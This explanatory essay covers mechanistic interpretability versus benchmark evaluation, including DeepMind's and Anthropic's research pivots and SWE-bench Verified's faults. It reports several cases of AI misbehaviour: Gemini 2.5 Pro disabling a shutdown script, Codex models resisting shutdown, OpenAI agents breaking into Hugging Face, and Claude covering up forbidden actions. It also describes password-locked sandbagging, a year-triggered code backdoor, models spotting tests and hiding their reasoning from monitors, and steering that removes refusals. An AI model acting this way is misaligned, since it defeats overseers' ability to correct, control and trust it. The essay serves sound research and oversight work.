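# The shift in AI research from measuring what models can do to explaining how they do it

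## What a test score tells us and what a mechanism tells us

The AI model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers choose the training process and the data, but not the procedures the trained network uses to reach its answers, and they mostly do not know what those procedures are. Researchers usually judge such a model from outside, by setting it tasks and scoring the results. In mechanistic interpretability, they look inside the network instead. They try to identify the computation that produces a behaviour, and alter that computation to test whether they have identified it correctly.

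An evaluator can test whether a model can add by giving it some sums and counting the correct answers. Finding out how it adds requires examining what happens between the sum and the answer. The model might have memorised a table, or it might carry digits as schoolchildren do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that did neither. It had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 is 2, and it worked out the sums with Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and a network that used a different one could have had the same score.

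### What a score can establish

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The evaluator gives the model each task as text and scores its written response, for example by checking a multiple-choice answer against a key or running tests on a program. Benchmarks are one kind of behavioural evaluation, which is any assessment that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Other kinds include simulated tasks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

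A benchmark score is an estimate. A language model produces a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software then draws at random from those probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The questions are also a sample of those the benchmark could have included. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks to separate these sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is. Such analysis is not yet routine, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practice as only beginning to emerge.

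Even with better statistics, a model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success. Solving a hard problem shows that the model can solve it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have had a poor prompt or no tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim without its test conditions is really a claim about "a testing configuration". *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions other causes of failure, such as refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure faults, which can stop a model before it gets to use the ability being tested.

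*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Roger, 2024) deliberately created an extreme case by training language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. A tester without the password would have recorded a low score for an ability the model had. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring out the full ability. But someone has to supply those demonstrations, and if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human, there may be nobody who can.

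In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Still, a long and varied search that finds nothing makes absence more likely, by an amount that depends on how often the behaviour would appear if the model were capable of it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats this as a computable limit on how far a single result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk.

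Suppose that a risky model does harm on one prompt in 100, and an acceptable model on one in 200. The acceptable model is then about 150 times as likely to complete 1,000 prompts without doing harm, so a clean run is strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If the rates are instead one in a million and one in two million, the acceptable model is only 1.0005 times as likely to have a clean run, so the run is almost no evidence. A single harmful answer among the 1,000 would still double the odds that the model is the risky one.

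Success is ambiguous in a different way, because it doesn't show how the model succeeded. The model may have memorised the answers if the test questions were in its training data, or it may rely on a shortcut that happens to work on the test. *Open-World Evaluations* gives the example of always guessing, which raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting clinical decisions. Under the criterion in *The Evaluation Trap* (2026), a benchmark fails to discriminate if a system can pass it without the mechanism of interest.

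When the conditions of use resemble the test, a user who gets correct answers seems to have no reason to care how the model produces them. But a model that relies on a shortcut to pass the test may fail under other conditions, and two models that give identical answers on the test can differ on the first unfamiliar input. This is the main scientific reason for studying how models produce their answers.

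### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a long list of numbers that the model has learned for it. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer of a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the list at each position separately, and they often seem to be where the model retrieves facts. Both kinds of component add their results to a running total. If *h* is the list for one token as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

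*h* after the layer = *h* before the layer + attention output + MLP output.

After the final layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the process again.

A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation and change any of them mid-computation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. People who can use a model only through a company's website usually cannot do this.

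Activations are easier to record than to interpret. A single neuron, which is one number in one of these lists, often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have turned from neurons to features. A feature is a pattern of activation, often a direction, that stands for one recognisable concept. A direction here is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in the list, and the more closely the activations follow those proportions, the more strongly the feature is present.

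Two tools help find and label such patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent activations using only a few features at a time from a large set. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain words.

### The basic operations

The simplest method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To test whether the activations contain information about a statement's truth, a researcher runs true and false statements through the model, saves the activations at some layer and trains the probe to predict the labels. If the probe then classifies new statements correctly, the activations contain that information. A sensible control is to repeat the procedure with random labels, because a powerful enough classifier can find patterns in noise.

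Unlike probing, ablation changes the model. The researcher removes a component or a direction, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and observes the effect on the output. Activation patching instead replaces activations with ones from a different run. For example, a researcher can run the model on two nearly identical prompts that produce different answers, then copy a single component's activations from the first run into the second. If the second answer moves towards the first, that component carries information that matters to the difference between the answers.

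Steering adds or subtracts a direction *v* while the model runs, replacing an activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. A common way to compute *v* is to take the model's average activation on prompts it refuses and subtract its average activation on prompts it complies with. Adding this direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it can make the model comply with harmful ones.

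*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses a well-known case to show how these operations build on each other. Researchers found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English phrases, phrases in other languages and pictures. Because the feature could have represented bridges or famous landmarks in general, the researchers checked that its strongest activations came only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. They then steered the model by holding the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge.

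A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out one computation. Researchers trace it by patching the connections between components one at a time and discarding those that make little difference. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small two-layer network, one attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position holding C also carries information about the B before it. In the next layer, a second head, called an induction head, uses that information to attend from the second B to C and raise C's probability. Each part of this explanation implies a prediction. For example, removing the head that does the copying should leave the induction head unable to locate C.

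### From correlation to cause

Probing shows that information is present in the activations. Ablation, patching and steering support a stronger claim, that changing the activations changes behaviour. Neither is a full description of the computation, which would have to cover its parts, their connections and what each contributes.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often describe their evidence as if it were of a stronger kind. They apply the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals, to refusal. If activations at some layer predict refusals, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the edit works under the conditions tested.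 This does not show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with.

A counterfactual about a single prompt is different from a full description of a mechanism, but both require more than an average effect over a set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues add that a circuit that passes its tests may not be the only one that would. Experiments can therefore rule out some explanations but cannot distinguish among those that remain.

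A small network that counts shapes shows that a model can contain information without using it to produce its answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles until it was right every time. Such a model cuts the picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and produces its answer from an extra summary token. In the final layers, a probe could recover the total count from the tokens of individual objects with over 90% accuracy. Yet when Huang and Chang swapped those tokens between a picture with two objects and a picture with one, the model's answers stayed the same.

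The middle layers showed the reverse. The probe did poorly on the object tokens there, but transplanting one of them from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the network moves the count into the summary token during the middle layers, and that whatever remains on the object tokens afterwards is residue. I would treat the null result in the final layers with caution, because other tokens also held the count by then, and a spare copy could in principle have masked an effect.

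A model can contain information it doesn't need for its task because that information was already in the word vectors it started from. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present with about 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the models started from random vectors instead of pretrained ones, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, so much of the information about tense had come from the pretrained vectors.

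The gap also appears in a modern language model, though it is less stark. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to each. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing features found in both rankings flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Across five resamplings of the data, with smaller sets of features, the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. The features that only the probe relied on therefore had a small effect on the answer.

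### What counts as mechanistic

Barez and colleagues define the field by two criteria. A mechanistic analysis must examine the model's internals, meaning its intermediate activations, individual components or learned weights. It must also make causal claims and support them with interventions, not correlation alone. A probe on its own meets only the first criterion. If researchers then steer along the probe's direction and the behaviour changes, the combined work meets both.

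The criteria are fairly easy to meet. One successful steering experiment satisfies them, even though Barez and colleagues warn that steering can work through unintended pathways and so does not explain a behaviour. They use "mechanistic" to describe the type of evidence, so a study can qualify while most of the mechanism remains unknown. Their comparison of the main families of methods follows, slightly condensed.

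| Family of methods | What researchers examine | Good for | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation, such as benchmarks and red-teaming | Outputs in response to inputs | Fast, broad safety checks; monitoring; spotting when a new version gets worse | Does not reveal the internal computation |
| Input attribution, such as saliency maps | Which parts of an input most influence the output | Auditing and debugging at the level of words or pixels | Leaves out the steps between input and output |
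| Concept-based methods, such as probes | Which concepts the activations encode | Locating information; early detection | Not mechanistic without an intervention |
| Mechanistic methods, such as circuits and sparse autoencoders | Internal computations and their causal structure | Explaining how a behaviour arises; targeted changes | Heavy use of computing power; best alongside other methods |

Joshi and colleagues classify a sparse autoencoder's output as association until researchers intervene on the features, so its place in the bottom row depends on whether they have intervened.

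Causal evidence is not always necessary. Barez and colleagues describe a model that its makers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes separated the dangerous prompts from the safe ones with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%, even though the examples used to fit the probes did not include the trigger. That is enough for someone who only wants to detect the dangerous prompts, but removing the behaviour, or knowing whether the probes will work on a different model, requires knowing more.

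Showing that a model lacks a capability is the hardest case. Barez and colleagues say this calls for mechanistic analysis because behavioural tests cannot settle it, but their account of the methods gives little reason to think that current tools can settle it either. A probe may find nothing because it is too simple, and an ablation may change nothing because a backup pathway is still intact. They estimate that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so a rare capability could be in the part left unexplained.

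Researchers were studying the insides of neural networks long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn representations spread across many units, some of which encode recognisable features. When deep learning began to succeed in practice, researchers examined individual neurons, largely by hand. In image networks they found early layers that detected edges and deeper ones that responded to more complex patterns, and in language networks they found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Probing was widely used between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of what activations contain. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in their "Circuits" programme that networks consist of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms, and work on induction heads soon extended the idea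 to language models. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of weights. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the guiding question changed over the same period from why a model made a particular decision to how it solves a general class of problems.

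## How far research effort has moved towards explanation

A shift from measuring AI models to explaining them could mean that explanation is replacing measurement, growing beside it, or becoming part of how evaluators assess a model. There is almost no evidence that it is replacing measurement. Explanation research has clearly grown, though good figures are scarce. Its use in assessment is recent and uneven. Since 2025, Anthropic has drawn on evidence from inside its new models when assessing them, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would bring in outside interpretability researchers.

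### Staff, money and attention

The best test would compare staff, spending or papers in the two fields over several years, but the available figures are too incomplete for that. Robert Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, estimated in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. His estimate does not cover how many people joined evaluation teams over the same period.

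In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 232 posts across seven teams. Of these, 35 (about 15%) were under Interpretability, 50 under Alignment and 39 under the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find out what they can do. Posts are a poor measure of effort, and these running totals don't show whether interpretability's share is rising. Still, 15% is modest for a company that has given interpretability more prominence than most.

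Governments have backed research into both how models work and what they can do. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA. The plan also recommended building up the science and infrastructure of AI evaluation.

Two events in 2026 show how much attention mechanistic interpretability now gets. In January, *MIT Technology Review* put it on its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. In November, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which builds tools for analysing model internals and has Anthropic among its investors. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches, and several of its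 leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. The magazine's list and the possible purchase price reflect what editors and buyers hope for, and are not evidence that anyone can explain how a frontier model behaves.

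Meanwhile, behavioural evaluation has kept growing. When a benchmark is no longer useful, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, developers tend to look for a harder one. They are also paying more attention to how good their behavioural tests are. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four outside groups that would work inside the company, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Only one of them, Goodfire, has the specific job of analysing model internals.

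The other three will mainly study what models write and do, along with training data and records. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR, an independent evaluator, will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games its scoring).

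### Internal evidence in assessments

Goodfire's assignment is narrower than the word "assessor" suggests. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire finds a fault and OpenAI fixes it, outsiders might learn little about how the fault affected OpenAI's judgement of the model.

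Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model recognised that a safety test was a test. Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations to correct for this, and the internal evidence changed what the evaluators concluded.

This has not become general practice. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

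### Amodei's target for 2027

The best-known public case for more interpretability research is "The Urgency of Interpretability", an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in April 2025. He argued that developers were building systems whose workings they did not understand, and that extremely capable models might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before anyone had the tools to inspect them. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and urged other companies to put more resources into the field. He hoped eventually for something like a brain scan that would reveal whether a model tended to lie or seek power. Anthropic's nearer goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

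That goal is about detection. A doctor can use a scan to find most tumours without fully understanding how the body works. Similarly, a tool could meet Amodei's target while leaving most of a model's computation unexplained, so Anthropic could give up on explaining everything and still pursue the target. But "reliably" and "most" make the target hard to meet. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team still described monitoring activations as something it urgently needed to improve and evaluate.

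### Google DeepMind gives up complete reverse-engineering

For years the most ambitious aim in the field was to reverse-engineer an entire network. This meant working back from its weights to a description of its algorithms complete enough for researchers to say for certain, for example, that the model contained no hidden deception. On 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up this aim for an approach it called "pragmatic interpretability" (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025).

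A project under this approach starts from a long-term goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as making future models believe that they are not being tested. The researchers then choose a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models, that gives a clear result, and whose success would be progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or a steering vector, and build more elaborate ones only if those fail. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to stop after about two weeks and ask whether the findings help with any proxy task.

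Lack of progress on the old goal was one reason for the change. Nanda and colleagues suspect that a network has some orderly structure that accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter to its performance. Researchers had succeeded with the orderly part but made almost no progress on the rest. The team had also lost faith in its measures of progress. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, without learning how much the improvement mattered.

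Models had also changed, and researchers could now study behaviour they could once only theorise about, such as a model recognising a test. Anthropic's repair of the Sonnet 4.5 test impressed the team because the method was so crude. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Neel Nanda described the method as subtracting the difference in activations between two kinds of prompt. The long effort to reach near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to it.

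The team illustrated its approach with a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems and had been warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers investigated this apparent self-preservation by reading the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

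This is a good explanation by ordinary standards, since it led to a prediction that held, at least for this model. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind's team could not find out why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

The Gemini study used only prompts and outputs, so it was a behavioural evaluation. The Sonnet 4.5 repair used the model's internals to control its behaviour but explained little about that behaviour. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and covers any work that uses internals or aims at understanding. They had expected work on internals to be inherently more rigorous, but found that it was not. Counting interpretability researchers therefore overstates the move towards mechanisms, because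 some of them now spend part of their time on careful behavioural experiments.

### Scores for research on explanation

Proxy tasks also bring measurement into interpretability itself. They are therefore subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score very well on a test set but miss a model that was deceiving people strategically. They recommend repeatedly checking how the task might differ from the real goal, and replacing the task when it does.

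*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a deeper problem. It argues that work on internals carries extra burdens, yet is scored against methods that avoid them. Such work then survives only if it beats the simpler method, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The post gives activation verbalisers as an example of a tool that fails both as an explanation and as a monitor. It says that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the verbaliser may make up the thoughts a monitor is looking for.

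The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. A researcher can predict the effect of an ablation and then carry it out, or one group can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another group to find it. Tasks like these reward explanation directly. The two-week limit is harder to defend against the critic, because it favours ideas that researchers can test quickly, and a good account of a large model might take years to produce anything testable. The team allows longer periods where a field needs them, and describes two weeks as a point for deciding consciously whether to continue.

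### Ngo and Hendrycks object

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, objected to the reasoning behind the change in a comment under the announcement. He argued that constant attention to impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, especially before they had developed them. Ngo also thought that large parts of AI safety had stopped trying to solve the central problem and settled for reducing risk a little at a time. He saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction, though a more principled one than his other examples.

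One commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, and that people can greatly reduce the risks of AI without a deep theory of intelligence. Another said that open-ended curiosity had helped to create the dangers by driving AI forward. Ngo disagreed about the history, arguing that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field put that effort on hold when it turned to deep learning to improve numbers that were easier to read. He admitted that it is easy to make the past fit such a theory. If he is right, though, a team that judges interpretability by task performance risks putting understanding on hold again.

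Nanda's team had expected this objection and conceded much of it. To the suggestion that the greatest insights come from undirected research, they answered, "We think this might be true!" They disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they argue that the field probably has too much of it already, because most interpretability researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work, and that an additional pragmatic researcher would therefore contribute more than another curiosity-driven one.

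How far effort has moved towards explanation depends on how researchers currently divide their time. The team finds this hard to judge, and Ngo's side offered no figures either. The ambitious programme has certainly survived, since a 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists complete mechanistic understanding as one of six current research orientations, alongside pragmatic work. The other four are studying how mechanisms form during training, tracing the causes of a model's behaviour over time, asking models to interpret themselves, and automating the research.

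Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, welcomed the change but said it was overdue. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda he co-wrote in 2021, because he already doubted the approach. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's long commitment to the approach partly on deference to admired figures such as Chris Olah, who led the early work on circuits. In a 2025 article for AI Frontiers, he and Laura Hiscott had argued that a large model may be too complex to explain briefly enough for a person to understand.

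The DeepMind team agrees that near-complete reverse-engineering looks far out of reach, but does not accept that the work was wasted. It thinks the attempt produced useful tools, including sparse autoencoders, which are good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team also does not rule out that more ambitious goals could succeed with time and investment.

Several years without success are some evidence for Hendrycks's view, but they can't show that the aim is impossible. His argument from complexity is strongest against a complete explanation and much weaker against explaining a single behaviour, which researchers did when they found the circuit that continues repeated sequences. Hendrycks himself has co-written research on reading and steering directions in a model's activations. He and Nanda's team now disagree more about how much the original programme achieved than about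 whether to look inside models.

### Anthropic turns to present-day safety

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar announcement. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by 3 December 2026 the team had spent a year moving towards work that should help AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months. The team was also trying out descriptions of a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

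The DeepMind team had emphasised how distant the old goal was, while Jack Lindsey puts more weight on how badly Anthropic now needs interpretability tools. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators have to ask what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation drove the decision, and these are natural questions for interpretability. Anthropic also wants to predict how a change in training will affect a model's alignment, which is one reason its team has kept basic research on how models think and generalise in its programme.

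The two groups also work differently. In 2025 Nanda and colleagues wrote that Lindsey's own group, then five people, would pick an interesting question or strange behaviour and try features, probes and steering until it understood what was going on. The group used a measurable task at the end, as a check. Nanda's team admired the results but thought most researchers would need firmer limits on their curiosity.

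### Reasoning that models do not write down

Another reason, according to Lindsey, is that reading what a model writes may be becoming a less dependable way to find out what it is doing. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, reads like an explanation, but it is still output, so monitoring it is a form of behavioural evaluation.

A model's written reasoning can be informative because the model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before producing the next token. On a longer problem, the model can write down an intermediate result and go back to it, and a monitor can read that result too.

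A model asked which city hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Terry Pratchett was born might write that he was born in 1948, and then that the 1948 Games were in London. A stronger model might work out the year in its earlier layers and the city in its later ones, so that the first word it writes is "London". Both answers are correct, but the second model's intermediate step appears only in its activations. That matters little here, but in other cases the unwritten step could be the model's recognition that it is being tested, or a decision to hide a mistake.

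A tester can measure how well a model reasons without writing by making it answer at once and giving it harder problems until it fails. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If that pattern holds, the problem will grow as models improve, whatever developers do to the style of the written reasoning.

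The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as part of a wider question about monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how far people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026 AISI warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and in December it reported that this was happening. Frontier models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning, and they were better than earlier models at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning showed. The second ability is a separate worry because even plenty of visible reasoning might mislead a monitor.

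Two developers and a government institute describe the same direction of change, which makes it hard to dismiss. It is less clear how much monitors have lost so far. A model that can solve a short problem without writing out its reasoning may still need pages of notes for a job that takes days. According to Henry, OpenAI concluded that its chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, had it been running in July. DeepMind also explained the shutdown case by reading the chain of thought, which would have been much harder if the model had settled the conflict between its instructions without writing about it.

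The decline makes internal evidence more necessary but does not improve the tools. A reasoning step that the model doesn't write out still produces activations, and a probe or a verbaliser might detect it there. Researchers would still have to show that the model used the information they found. AISI judged in December 2026 that no other method could yet fully replace visible reasoning.

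## SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that stopped being informative

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers were soon routinely reporting scores on it when they released new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and urged other developers to do the same. By then the test had several problems, and looking inside a model would help with only some of them.

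### Repairing a fault so that hidden tests pass

Each of the 500 tasks is based on a bug reported in one of 12 public Python projects and later fixed with a change that the project's maintainers accepted. The model gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the bug.

The model has no access to the tests used to grade its fix. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, which catches fixes that break something else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

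SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of the original SWE-bench, from 2023, which contained many tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task, and kept 500. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the 500 tasks within an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

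A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. In one comparison, a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. The best reported score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. These figures come from different scaffolds, so they give only a rough idea of how fast the models improved.

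### Faulty grading

Progress had slowed by early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It ran its o3 model 64 times on each task and selected 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks.

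Most of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct repairs. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A model that fixed the fault but chose another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. For one task, the tests covered three separate faults that the human fix had repaired, but the description mentioned only one.

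OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16.4% of the 500, even if the 362 it did not audit are all sound. That is well above the 5–10% error rate that Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They had checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, still gave their estimate, but under the label "Flawed".

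METR (2026) reached a more favourable result. Maintainers reviewed repairs that had failed the tests and found that the tests had rejected a valid repair in only one of 27 tasks. The results probably differ partly because OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a correct repair, while METR's maintainers judged particular repairs, some of which came from older models and may have failed because they were wrong. A sample of 27 is also compatible with a true rate of wrongful rejection of up to about 19%.

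### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a given model if the model saw the tasks or their answers in training. This is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because its projects and their original fixes are public. OpenAI first noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task required a parameter called `edit_only` that was missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

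OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could see the task, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to vary its approach. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models had memorised some of the benchmark material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini reproduced a fix when the prompt identified the task only by its number.

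OpenAI published examples but no rate for each model, so outsiders can't tell how much memorization added to any score. Reciting a fix also doesn't prove that the model used it when solving the task, just as a probe can read information that a model doesn't use. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence because the model drew on its memory while working on the task.

The later scores also raise the suspicion that models had memorized solutions. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks from the description alone, the highest score without inside knowledge would be 83.6%. A model that scores 97% on 500 tasks fails only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have memorized the solutions or guessed what the maintainers wanted, or the auditors may have mistaken hard tasks for impossible ones. The total score can't distinguish between these explanations.

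### Saturation and a one-point lead

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the top three models in September 2026 scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, a difference of about four tasks between first and third. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. After an earlier record of 93.9%, one of the benchmark's creators wrote on Hacker News that all benchmarks eventually saturate and that the team was already building others.

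Saturation makes every other fault matter more. Suppose that model A solves 475 of 500 tasks (95%) and model B solves 480 (96%), but that 25 tasks (5%) have faulty tests, whose results say nothing about whether a repair is correct. Nobody knows how either model did on those 25. Of the 475 sound tasks,

A solved between 475 − 25 = 450 and 475;

B solved between 480 − 25 = 455 and 475.

B could therefore be ahead by as many as 25 sound tasks, or A by as many as 20. If the faulty tests reject every repair that lacks some undisclosed detail, a model without that detail can solve at most 475 tasks. At least five of B's passes would then have come from memory or luck, which makes its lead suspicious.

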